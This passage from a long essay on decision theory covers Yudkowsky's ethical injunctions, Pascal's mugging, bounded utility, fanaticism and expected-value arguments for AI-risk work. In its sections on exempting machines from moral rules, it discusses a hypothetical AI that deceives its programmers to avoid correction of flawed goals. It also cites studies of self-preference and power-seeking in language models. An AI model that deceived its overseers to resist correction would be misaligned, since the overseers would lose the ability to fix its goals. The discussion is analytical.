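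One might object that the model could just as easily be wrong in the other direction. Alexander answers that if the model is flawed, we should return to what we believed before we saw it, which in this case was 50%. The correction therefore does not apply to a lottery with a billion players. Even if we have misunderstood how the lottery works, we have no reason to think it favours Bob over anyone else, so his chance remains one in a billion.

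His real example was the Large Hadron Collider. Some LessWrong readers had put the chance that it would destroy the world as low as 1 in 10^25, because cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. Alexander replied that if we are only 99% sure of this argument, it can reduce our estimate of the risk by a factor of about 100 at most. Physicists had found a gap in the cosmic-ray argument, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. They then ruled out the danger with a different argument, based on white dwarf stars.

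### Doing the sum and then using one's gut

For everyday decisions, Yudkowsky recommended a looser procedure. LessWrong's *Do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut* traces it to a July 2008 post, where he argued that people often reason better with their gut feelings than with probabilities they have put into words, even though this leaves them open to a sure loss. In an example that his colleague Anna Salamon reported, someone choosing an apartment should add up the rent and the value of the time spent commuting, then take the apartment that feels right even if the total favours another.

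The sum is still useful because it makes her consider the commute and may reveal inconsistencies. The economist Alfred Marshall gave similar advice in 1906, when he told a colleague to use mathematics as shorthand, translate the result into English, find examples from real life, and burn the mathematics.

This is sensible when the numbers are guesses and the stakes are ordinary. It does little to protect against corrupted hardware, since the would-be ruler also has a gut feeling that she should be in charge. It also doesn't help with distant strangers, because the surveys on scope insensitivity suggest that people's feelings barely change with the numbers involved. Someone deciding how to reason therefore has to know which kind of mistake they are likely to make.

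### The exemption for machines

Yudkowsky explained why machines were different with a philosopher's puzzle, in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push one innocent person in front of it. He argued that a human should refuse, because a person with corrupted hardware can never be as certain of the facts as the puzzle requires. But in a society of AIs with no built-in tendency to be corrupted by power, he wrote, it would be right to kill one to save five.

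He accepted the second half of this reply but thought the first half was a dodge, because life can force such choices on people. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* endorses the rule for humans but not for "a society of AIs that make well-calibrated estimates", meaning that things they consider 90% likely happen about 90% of the time. He would not be alarmed if a Friendly AI, his term for one designed to benefit humanity, decided to sacrifice one person to save five. He wrote that corruption by power was a biological adaptation and would not appear in a Friendly AI's code.

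Some readers noticed that the philosopher R. M. Hare had already made a similar division. In his account, ordinary people should mostly follow rules, while an "archangel" with perfect knowledge and no bias could work out the best action each time. Unlike Hare, Yudkowsky hoped to help build such a being.

Yudkowsky did want injunctions for a machine that was still under construction. *Ethical Injunctions* describes an AI whose programmers have made a mistake in its goals, so that it wants to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. The AI might conclude that it should deceive its programmers to keep them from correcting the mistake. Yudkowsky therefore wanted a rule that would automatically shut the AI down if it decided that fooling them was right, without letting it recalculate. He had used the term for machines before he applied it to people, and his 2001 design proposal, *Creating Friendly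 AI 1.0*, has a section on ethical injunctions. He admitted in 2008 that he had not worked out the mathematics, and said in the comments that a mature Friendly AI would not need such rules.

The exemption therefore covers only a finished machine that really is Friendly, and an observer may not know whether a given machine qualifies. Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to find a better option than killing anyone, so suppose that a Friendly AI recommends killing an innocent person in one decision out of 10,000, and a faulty AI in one out of 100. If the programmers were 90% sure that their AI was Friendly, such a recommendation should raise their estimate that the AI is faulty from 10% to about 92%. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning about deception, they should treat the recommendation as a warning. He avoids this conclusion by assuming that the AI is Friendly and that no third option exists,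 much as the philosopher assumes that pushing someone will certainly save five lives.

Good calibration would not make an AI safe either, because an AI whose goal was to fill the universe with smiley faces could correctly predict every consequence of its actions and still kill people.

### Could anyone check?

Readers immediately questioned the exemption. One asked how anyone could know that an AI was uncorrupted when corrupted humans had written it. Checking its source code would mean outwitting programmers skilled enough to win contests for disguising what a program does. Another asked whether corruption came from the peculiar history of our species or from pressures that would also act on competing AIs. A third doubted that corruption needed a special adaptation, because a person can become corrupt by gaining power and behaving as before. A builder who does favours for his friends is a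 good friend, but he would be corrupt if he kept doing so as a politician.

These objections have become harder to dismiss because of how developers now make AI systems. Developers train a language model to predict text, most of it by humans, and then reward answers that score well, rather than writing the model's dispositions in code. The model can pick up human habits from the text, and if the scoring is imperfect, training can also reward answers that only look good. Training can therefore produce a mind that misjudges in its own favour, as natural selection did.

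In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) found a simple form of this bias. They gave models a list of good and bad words and asked them to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. On OpenAI's public website, 98% of GPT-4o's answers favoured GPT over Gemini. Through the programming interface, where the model was not told which system it was, the share was 53%, close to chance. It rose to 94% when the researchers told the model that it was ChatGPT, and fell to 0.2% when they told it that it was Gemini. The preference also affected how models judged job candidates and proposals for AI technology, and telling Gemini to be unbiased made no difference.

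Favouring a name is very different from seizing power, and newer models have since replaced the ones Lehr and colleagues tested. In *SysAdmin* (2026), a test designed to detect power-seeking, graders flagged it in only 1.82% of the 2,800 tasks that seven leading models completed. But Yudkowsky expected machines to lack self-serving bias because they had not evolved, and the models that favoured their own names had not evolved either. Anyone who wants to exempt a machine from the rules therefore needs direct evidence about how that machine judges.

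Another reason for rules does not depend on bias. A reader pointed out in 2008 that it is easier to check whether someone has kept a rule than whether she has correctly worked out what is best. Yudkowsky agreed, and said he had thought mainly about how rules help individuals reason. The point applies at least as strongly to machines. People supervising an AI may be able to find out whether it lied to them, but if it is much more capable than they are, they have little hope of checking its calculation that the lie was for the best.

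## Pascal's mugging

In the summer of 2006, Yudkowsky discussed a puzzle about tiny probabilities with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff. He published it on Overcoming Bias in October 2007 as *Pascal's Mugging*, three months before he told readers to "shut up and multiply". In the puzzle, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but 3^^^^3 is so large that even a minute probability that he is telling the truth gives a vast number of expected deaths, so the calculation seems to favour paying him.

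Yudkowsky meant this mainly as a fault in a kind of AI, not as a dilemma for people. He imagined an AI that reasons by a bounded version of Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that no real computer can carry out in full. A human would laugh at the mugger, but the AI would have no separate common sense to check its calculation against. Remote possibilities like the mugger's claim could therefore govern everything it did, while the fate of the Earth hardly affected its decisions.

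Yudkowsky would have refused to pay. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars," he wrote. He took this as evidence that his mind did not use the method he had described. He thought he might have a solution if he could formalise whatever made him refuse, but he did not have one yet.

### Why the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks

Solomonoff induction, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, assigns each hypothesis a probability before any evidence comes in. This probability, called the Solomonoff prior, halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that describes the hypothesis, so a hypothesis that needs 20 more bits than another is about a million times less probable. The rule is a precise form of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations.

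For most large numbers, this penalty is strong enough to offset the number of victims. Writing out a number N that has no pattern takes about log₂ N bits, which makes the hypothesis about N times less probable, so the mugger gains nothing by threatening more people.

But some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Suppose the mugger's story takes 10,000 bits to describe without the number of victims, and specifying a googolplex of victims takes another 100. The probability of the whole story is then 2^−10,100, or about 10^−3,040. Multiplying a googolplex by this probability removes only about 3,040 of the googolplex's googol zeros.

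The number in Yudkowsky's example, 3^^^^3, is far larger than 3^^^3, the tower of 3s in the dust-speck puzzle. Each extra arrow in the notation repeats the operation before it. Reaching 3^^^^3 means using the value of each tower as the height of the next, for about 3^^^3 rounds. A short program can specify this calculation, even though no computer in our universe could finish it. The Solomonoff prior penalises only the length of the program, not the time or memory it needs.

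### De Blanc's theorem

The trouble does not require a mugger, as de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He modelled the environment as an unknown function that takes a number (the agent's action) and returns a number (the result). The agent has tried finitely many actions and is considering a new one. De Blanc assumed that:

- the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits what it has seen so far
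- these probabilities never fall below some positive lower bound that a computer could calculate from the program for each function
- the size of the agent's utility, positive or negative, is always at least that of some computable function that grows without limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of the new action is undefined because the sum of probability times utility over all the hypotheses does not converge.

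To prove this, de Blanc numbered all possible programs and let B(x) be the largest number that any of the first x programs returns for the new action. B is related to the Busy Beaver numbers, which grow too fast for any program to compute, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc constructed a series of hypotheses that agree with everything the agent has seen but give the new action a utility at least as large as B. By his second assumption, the improbability of these hypotheses (1 divided by their probability) can grow no faster than a computable function. The utility therefore exceeds the improbability infinitely often. Each time it does, probability times utility is at least 1 in size, so the sum of these terms cannot converge.

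A bounded utility function stays between two finite values, so its expected utilities always converge. For computable utility functions, then, expected utility exists in this setting if and only if utility is bounded. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly, such as AIXI, a theoretical design for an ideal AI by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. De Blanc assumed that the agent's utility depends only on what it perceives, and admitted that this is like caring about your perception of your friends instead of the friends themselves.

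An AI that met de Blanc's conditions would have no defined expected utility for paying the mugger, refusing him, or doing anything else it had not already tried, so it could not use expected utility to choose among these actions. De Blanc listed some ways to avoid this problem, such as considering fewer hypotheses or using a utility function that no computer can calculate, and thought that bounding utility might be the simplest.

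### Wagers with finite stakes

The puzzle is named after Blaise Pascal's argument that a person should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. A standard reply is that other gods might reward other beliefs, or even only atheists. Yudkowsky thought this easily answered the original wager, because a critic can argue that infinite rewards are all the same size and cancel out. The stakes in Pascal's mugging are finite, so they cancel only if the probabilities match exactly.

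Several readers of *Pascal's Mugging* thought the mugger was as likely to kill the people if paid as if refused, since he might kill them only if paid. One reader pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might save or destroy vast numbers of people, yet nobody worries about it. Others answered that the mugger's threat is at least slight evidence about what he will do. Yudkowsky added that an AI would calculate the difference between the two probabilities without any bias towards zero. Even if the difference were one part in 2^googolplex, multiplying it by 3^^^^3 would still give practically 3^^^^3. If the difference favoured refusing, the AI would refuse, but for an equally strange reason.

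Readers also noted that anyone known to pay muggers would attract more of them. This gives a person in an alley a good reason to refuse, but it does not help the AI, which can think of such possibilities without anyone threatening it.

The puzzle reached academic philosophy through a short dialogue by Nick Bostrom, who credited Yudkowsky with the name. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) has an unarmed mugger ask Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres. Pascal values every happy day equally, without limit, and the money is worth one happy day to him. He puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days and the loss is only one.

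Pascal's mistake may be to name a single probability for every promise before hearing what it is. He is more careful earlier in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger one chance in a thousand of repaying ten times the money but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much, because he doubts that the mugger has it. If he had lowered his estimate in the same way for the happy days, he could have kept his wallet.

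Yudkowsky later complained that Bostrom's numbers were too small to show the problem. He was willing to put the probability that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10^18, which would make the offer a bad one. The problem he had in mind begins with numbers such as a googolplex, where no reasonable-looking penalty for complexity lowers the probability enough to offset the payoff.

### Bounding utility

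Suppose a woman values each life almost equally when the numbers are modest, but treats no outcome as better than saving a quadrillion lives or worse than losing a quadrillion. She could save a thousandth of a life, on average, by giving five dollars to a good charity. She will pay the mugger only if she thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is above one in 10^18, however many lives he claims are at stake.

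Bounding the utility function is the most orthodox repair. Savage's axioms already imply a bounded utility function, as the decision theorist Peter Fishburn showed in 1970, so anyone who accepts those axioms as the standard for rational choice should have one. Replacing a nonnegative utility function f with f/(f + 1) keeps outcomes in the same order and all utilities below 1, but it alters the gaps between utilities, and choices between gambles depend on those gaps. The replacement therefore has a drawback, although a reader of *Pascal's Mugging* suggested it had none.

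Yudkowsky did not want to accept this consequence. He gave a mock prize for scope insensitivity to a reader who remarked that killing 3^^^^^3 puppies does not feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3. If every life counts the same no matter how many others there are, the value of saving lives has no upper limit.

A limit also makes a person's choices depend on people she cannot affect. Let the value of a world in which N people have good lives be

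N / (N + 1 quadrillion)

Suppose an agent can either save a quadrillion people for certain or take a 1% chance of saving a thousand quadrillion. If nobody else ever exists, the certain rescue adds 0.5 to expected utility and the gamble adds about 0.01, so she should choose the certain rescue. But if 999 quadrillion other people have already lived good lives in distant galaxies, the certain rescue adds about 0.000001 and the gamble 0.000005, so she should gamble, even though her choice doesn't affect those other people.

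The exponential utility function that favoured saving 400 people for certain does not have this problem, because a fixed number of people elsewhere only rescales it. But it is bounded above and not below, and it gives more weight to each additional death. Someone with this function would therefore be easier to rob by threatening to kill people than someone who counted every life equally. Only linear and exponential functions are unaffected by people elsewhere, so any function bounded at both ends is affected by them.

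The programmer Wei Dai suggested giving each person a weight that falls with the number of bits needed to pick that person out within the universe, so that the total weight of everyone in a simulation could never grow faster than the simulation's probability shrank. Yudkowsky asked whether his life would become more valuable if he put a huge arrow in orbit pointing at him, since he would then be easier to locate. Dai agreed that it would, but replied that the arrow would raise the value of everyone near Yudkowsky by almost the same factor, so it might not change many decisions. Even if it changed few decisions, it is hard to see why being easy to locate should matter morally.

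### Hanson's leverage penalty

In the comments, Robin Hanson suggested changing the probabilities instead. If 3^^^^3 people exist, only a handful can be in a position to decide the fate of all the others. Someone who does not yet know which of these people she is should therefore put her chance of being in that position at about one in 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky answered "Aha!" and later named this adjustment the leverage penalty.

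Suppose that, leaving the penalty aside, the mugger's story has a probability q. If he threatens N people, then

expected deaths = N × q × 1/N = q

The penalty cancels the number of people out of the expected-utility calculation, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Unlike an arbitrary rule against large numbers, the penalty has a justification independent of Pascal's mugging.

A reader soon asked about a mugger who threatens to create a factory farm with 3^^^^^3 pigs. Hanson's argument assumed that the person deciding could have been any of those affected, but a pig could not have been the one considering the mugger's threat. Yudkowsky joked that this made his brain explode. He later restated the penalty so that it covered influence over anything, not just people.

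Yudkowsky found a more serious difficulty in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). The mugger now offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. When his listener refuses, he tears open the sky to reveal himself at a keyboard. She still doesn't believe him, because she began with a probability of one in a googolplex that he was telling the truth, and overcoming that would take more than a googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that her senses deliver about a megabit a second, so she would have to watch for more than 10^94 seconds. Long before then, it would be more likely that her neurons had produced the whole scene by chance.

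The same rule could stop a physicist from accepting good evidence. In the essay, a colleague finds a few simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. That would give everyone on Earth enormous influence over the future, so the physicist says the equations must be false, however well they fit. Yudkowsky had made a similar point in 2007 about the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They could not skip the calculation by assuming that so many deaths must be improbable, because an event does not become less likely when it would hurt more people.

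The penalty is less troublesome for a future the size of the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that about 10^80 centuries of life lie ahead and that the hundred billion people of Earth's history jointly decide what happens in those centuries. He puts the prior probability of being one of those people at around 10^−68. Overcoming that takes 226 bits of evidence, which a person can get by looking around the room. He therefore objected when critics applied the term "Pascal's mugging" to charities that work on AI risk.

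He also found a way to make the penalty respond to evidence. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth than if he is lying. If he has offered to save 3^^^3 people, the probability that he can do so rises from 1/3^^^3 to a billion divided by 3^^^3. Multiplying by 3^^^3 gives an expected billion lives saved, so the listener should pay. Her decision depends only on the strength of the evidence, and would be the same if he had offered to save 3^^^4 people. But she pays even though she is still practically certain that he is lying, and Yudkowsky admitted that he found this reasoning suspicious.

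The leverage penalty is also not enough by itself. If the listener assigns a probability of 1/N to saving N lives, 1/(N + 1) to saving N + 1 lives, and so on, each possibility contributes one expected life and the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combined the leverage penalty with the usual penalty for complexity. He called the combination his best current idea, but he was not sure that any possible reality could make both penalties true at once.

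A simpler response is to be almost certain that the mugger is lying, without deriving this confidence from a theory. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends this response as the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet. It concedes that a person who becomes more sceptical as the stakes rise could still take some very long shots.

### Ignoring small probabilities and penalising computation

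Many people's first reaction is that some probabilities are too small to bother with. The 2015 LessWrong post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* gives a reason. Suppose someone is offered 10^100 happy lives, with one chance in 10^21 that the offer is honest. Even if she accepted such an offer every second for 60 years, or about 1.9 billion times, the chance that every offer was false would be 0.999999999998. The post relies on the long-run argument for expected value, which doesn't apply here because no lifetime is long enough. It proposes ignoring any outcome that a person should expect less than once in her life.

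Its author noticed that people who followed this cutoff would not wear seat belts, since most drivers can expect less than one serious crash in their lives. A lower cutoff would justify seat belts again, but someone would have to choose the number. Commenters pointed out that a person who lives for 80 years would ignore a disaster that comes every 80.01 years on average, but might make preventing it the purpose of her life if it came every 79.99 years. One commenter invented an inverse lottery with 10,000 tickets, in which the organiser pays a dollar to every ticket holder except one, who has to pay him $20,000. People who ignored the one-in-10,000 chance of losing would take all the tickets, and the organiser would make $10,001.

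The rule also depends on how a person groups her risks. Suppose she ignores any risk less likely than one in 100,000, and someone offers her a penny to accept a one-in-a-million chance of catching a disease. She accepts. If she then accepts the same offer for a million different diseases, one at a time, she ends up with $10,000 and a 63% chance of catching at least one of them.

Ignoring probabilities below a cutoff breaks the independence axiom, as Allais's choices do. If someone prefers being cured to staying ill, independence requires her to prefer a gamble with a tiny chance of a cure to an otherwise identical gamble with the same chance of staying ill instead. But if that chance is below her cutoff, she is indifferent between the two gambles. Someone who used a cutoff against the mugger could not consistently criticise Allais's choices for violating independence.

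In his original post, Yudkowsky considered a different change to the Solomonoff prior, lowering the probability of hypotheses that need a great deal of time or memory to compute. Simulating 3^^^^3 people takes at least 3^^^^3 steps, so a strong enough penalty would cancel the threat. He called this a hack and asked whether it was true. Real galaxies take far more computation than tiny lights on a painted backdrop, and real quantum physics takes far more than a rough simulation of one person's mind, so someone with this prior would have to believe in the backdrop and the simulation. That seems much worse than a ceiling on utility, because it would distort her beliefs about everything she sees, not just about strangers with magic powers.

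### The philosophers' trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that giving up expected utility altogether would leave much of the problem in place. They imagine a dying woman who has a ticket from God for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. After 50,000 such trades, she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than a one in 10^21 chance of working, and she dies that night.

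Each exchange looks like a good one, since it multiplies the reward by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1%. It also multiplies the expected number of years by 9.99. But the whole series exchanges a certain year of life for almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of how good such gambles are must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- Timidity: in some cases, no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a very slight fall in its probability.
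- Recklessness: for any certain good and any probability, however tiny, some finite reward is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better than the certain good.
- Non-transitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

The proof has the same structure as the devil's trades. If a theory is not timid, then for any certain good there is a chain of gambles, each better than the one before but slightly less likely to succeed, that ends at a probability as low as one likes. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain good, so the theory is reckless.

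Buchak's extra weight on bad outcomes does not avoid this problem. If a person squares the probabilities and values every year equally, each of the devil's trades still multiplies her score by about 9.98. Someone who goes by expected value is reckless if she places no upper limit on value, and timid if she does.

Beckstead and Thomas find both options troubling. Timid theories make distant events matter to a choice that doesn't affect them, as in the example of the people in other galaxies. Reckless theories conflict with plausible principles about when one gamble is clearly better than another, and they rank any chance of an infinite reward above every finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager. Being unsure which theory is right doesn't avoid the problem, because a person who weighs theories of value by expected utility will be reckless if she gives even a little credence to a reckless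 one.

Recklessness is nearly the same as what other philosophers call fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of a vast enough good to any modest good that is certain. Wilkinson (2022) accepts it in *In defense of fanaticism*. Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of a donor with £1,500 who can buy mosquito nets that will almost certainly save a life. She can instead fund research on simulated brains that might let valuable life continue indefinitely, though the project is probably physically impossible. Fanaticism implies that she should fund the research if the possible future is good enough.

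Wilkinson argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. People who reject it must turn down attractive exchanges like the devil's. They must also either rank pairs of gambles with the same structure inconsistently or react absurdly strongly to tiny differences in probability. Their decisions can depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, and they may reject a ranking that they know they would accept if they learned more. The last point is especially awkward because if a donor knows she would fund the research whatever was discovered about ancient Egypt, she seems to have no good reason to buy the nets just because nobody has made the discovery.

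Critics have attacked the principles behind such arguments. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) finds that the general principles behind the arguments about distant events and about learning more are inconsistent with fanaticism, although restricted versions support it. In *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, Bottomley and Williamson (2024) reply to Wilkinson that a person can reasonably reject fanaticism if her attitude to risk changes with the size of the stakes. Paying the mugger and refusing both have strange results, and neither side has found a position that avoids them all. Strangeness alone is therefore not enough to refute either fanaticism or its rejection.

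The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a more radical conclusion from the devil's tickets. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he argues that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and that people can set it aside without being irrational, as humans have done for almost all of their history. A person can easily follow this advice, but an AI that could choose only by maximising expected utility could not, which is why Yudkowsky worried about such an AI.

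### Why this intuition and not Allais's?

Yudkowsky's treatment of the mugger looks like a double standard. In October 2007 he trusted his own feeling about the mugger and concluded that something was wrong with the calculation. Three months later, he told people with Allais's preferences that their feelings about a gamble did not show which choice was wiser.

Refusing to pay the mugger differs in principle from making Allais's choices, because no utility function fits those choices but many fit the refusal. A person who refuses may have a bounded utility function, or may think the mugger's story less probable than the Solomonoff prior implies. Either way, she can satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Her intuition therefore conflicts only with expected-utility theory combined with a particular prior and the assumption that the value of lives has no limit.

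That assumption is the moral part of "shut up and multiply", and Yudkowsky also relied on it for the 3^^^3 dust specks. The mugging is evidence against extending it to numbers of that size, because combining it with the Solomonoff prior leads to expected utilities that do not exist. Yudkowsky kept the assumption and looked for a better prior. Hanson's argument gave him an independent reason to change the prior, but he was looking for such a reason because he disliked the decision the Solomonoff prior led to.

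The argument from sure loss also favours bounded utility. Suppose a woman values happy years without limit, and a coin-tossing game pays 2 years if the first head comes up on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the average, so the expected number of years is infinite. Whatever she wins will be finite, so she will always give up a year of life to exchange her winnings for a new game. She then has a game identical to the one she started with, but has lost a year. A reader of *Pascal's Mugging* cited a proof by the philosopher Vann McGee that anyone with unbounded utilities and infinitely many possibilities to consider is open to a set of bets that loses for certain. Yudkowsky answered a related point by noting that no casino has infinite resources, but an agent with a Solomonoff prior has to give some probability to a world where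 a casino does.

The Allais problem states its probabilities, while nobody can estimate the chance that a stranger has magic powers. That uncertainty would strengthen the mugger's case rather than weaken it, because uncertainty about one's own reasoning usually makes tiny probabilities larger, as it did for the Large Hadron Collider. Yudkowsky replied in *Pascal's Muggle* that a person cannot raise the probability of every wild story in this way, because the total would exceed 1.

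In the same essay, the mugger points out that if a hole in the sky would convince Yudkowsky, he cannot consistently think the story as improbable as he says. Yudkowsky agrees that he is being "logically incoherent" but says that this is acceptable because he has limited computing power and cannot foresee everything his beliefs imply. If the sky really opened, he would conclude that his original probability had been a mistake, but imagining it gives him no reason to change his mind or pay. This is a sensible policy for a finite mind, but it is a large concession from someone who had written that leaving the Bayesian way always has a downside. The excuse is weaker for people with Allais's preferences, because two lines of algebra show that those preferences are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility.

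Like Savage after his lunch with Allais, Yudkowsky had a firm judgement that contradicted his principles, but unlike Savage he kept the judgement. A person can refuse the mugger without resolving such a conflict, but the designer of an AI that maximised expected utility would have to choose its prior and utility function in advance. Yudkowsky first described the problem of finding a suitable prior as "semi-open" and then changed this to "wide-open".

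## Expected value as a reason to work on AI risk

Some supporters of AI safety research used an argument much like the mugger's. They multiplied the value of humanity's whole future by a small increase in humanity's chance of survival. The argument's best-known critic was Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, an organisation that looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he reported that people often urged him to back the institute "even at a tiny probability of success" because its goal was so important.

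### How large the future might be

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains 10^13 stars, that the resources around each star could power 10^42 computer operations a second, and that simulating one human brain takes 10^17 operations a second:

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 people at any one time

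If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Bostrom also gave an estimate without simulated people. With ten billion biological humans around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and each second of delay would lose more than 10^13 lives.

Bostrom argued that reducing extinction risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, even though these numbers seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes very little of the future, while extinction wastes all of it. If the settled future would last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of up to ten million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could simplify their rule to "Minimize existential risk!", meaning the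 risk of events that would end intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Many people now use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction as well as the loss from delay, though the wiki page *Astronomical waste* suggests calling the loss from extinction "astronomical stakes".

Applied to a donation, the multiplication is startling. Ten million centuries with 10^23 people in each comes to 10^30 lives. If $1,000 lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10^15, then

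10^30 × 10^−15 = 10^15 lives saved on average

The same money spent on mosquito nets might save a fraction of one life. Even if the donor has overestimated her influence by a factor of a trillion, her donation would still save a thousand lives in expectation.

Bostrom openly stated his moral premises, which include that a person's welfare must not count for less because many others are happy or because it comes later. His main argument also treats creating a good life as a gain, a premise that "shut up and multiply" did not need when the lives in question already existed. A ceiling on utility weakens the argument considerably. Someone who treats no outcome as better than saving a quadrillion lives would value the $1,000 donation at one life, which is about as good as the nets.

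Bostrom's paper is not about AI in particular. To conclude from it that they should donate to AI safety, a person also has to believe that AI is a serious threat to humanity's survival and that the donation would reduce the threat. The size of the future is not evidence for either belief.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Karnofsky objected to treating a rough guess as if it were the expected value, not to doing as much expected good as possible. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) gives his example of a passer-by who can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit. If she guesses wildly that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives, taking the guess literally means she should leave the child and fund the research.

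His remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, in this case a view of how much good such actions usually do. The review site BeerAdvocate did something similar by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer's record, each at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews would then score 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70.

For charities, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. Suppose that the value of actions follows a bell curve, or normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a charity is worth X, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of s. Bayes' theorem gives an average of the prior's mean and the estimate, each weighted by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

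adjusted value = (0 × 1 + X × 1/s²) ÷ (1 + 1/s²) = X ÷ (1 + s²)

An estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000 ÷ 1,000,001, or about 0.001. With an error of 10, it shrinks to 1,000 ÷ 101, or about 9.9.

When the error is as large as the estimate, a larger claim is worth less. A claim of a million with an error of a million shrinks to 0.000001, so a mugger weakens his case by naming a larger number. Karnofsky contrasted this with the common precaution of assuming a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless, which still values a claim of 1,000 at 0.1 and a claim of a million at 100.

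Karnofsky meant the formula as an illustration and trusted his intuitions more than the formula. In the comments, Amodei compared explicit expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but unworkable.

### Why the shape of the prior matters

The answer of 9.9 should make a reader doubt the bell curve. Someone measured the charity at 1,000 with a usual error of only 10, so a true value of 9.9 would mean the measurement was off by 99 times that error. If the bell curve were right, the chance of getting such a measurement would be less than one in 10^2,000.

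*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply posted on LessWrong in 2013, makes this objection at length. A bell-curve prior nearly rules out exceptional charities before anyone has looked for them, because it makes a value of 10 about 10^22 times less likely than a value of 0. The post quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities that try to save lives in rich ones. Someone with a bell-curve prior would have considered such a large difference practically impossible.

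A prior with heavier tails gives more probability to extreme values. Suppose, for example, that one charity in a million is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth nothing. This prior has almost the same mean and standard deviation as Karnofsky's, but good evidence affects it very differently. The table shows what an estimate of 1,000 becomes after adjustment.

| Error of the estimate | Bell-curve prior | One charity in a million is worth 1,000 |
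|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0016 |
| 200 | 0.025 | 212 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 1,000 |

The last column is the prior odds of one in a million multiplied by how many times more likely the estimate is if the charity is worth 1,000 than if it is worth nothing. That ratio is only 1.65 when the estimate has an error of 1,000, but about 268,000 when the error is 200. Karnofsky's warning about wild guesses therefore holds under either prior, but under the heavier-tailed one a careful estimate can overcome the initial doubt.

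Karnofsky thought the crucial question was whether the probability of doing at least X amount of good falls faster than X rises. The 2013 reply gives an example of a prior that meets this condition, in which the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars is (10/X)^1.5. Under this prior, the chance of saving 1,000 lives, as claimed for international aid, is one in 1,000, and the chance of saving 100,000, as claimed for work on existential risk, is one in a million. The larger claim is a thousand times less likely but a hundred times as valuable, so it needs only ten times as much evidence. If the exponent were 1 or less, the average value of a charity would be infinite, and the difficulties of Pascal's mugging would return.

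Karnofsky answered that he had never thought the adjustment ruled out every charity that works on existential risk, only those with no strong case beyond the size of the stakes. He added that helping anyone may have distant effects that a calculation leaves out, so ordinary aid might also have a small chance of an enormous benefit.

The 2013 reply gave a rough estimate of one such effect. If a poor country of 100 million people brings the settlement of space forward by a month, saving one life there is worth about as much as lowering extinction risk by one in 10^19. A billion dollars of aid, at $1,000 a life, would then match a reduction of roughly one in several trillion, which a serious programme against extinction should easily beat. The month is a guess, and the calculation ignores any effect of aid on political stability, but aid would need very large hidden effects to do as much good.

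### Large stakes also multiply mistakes

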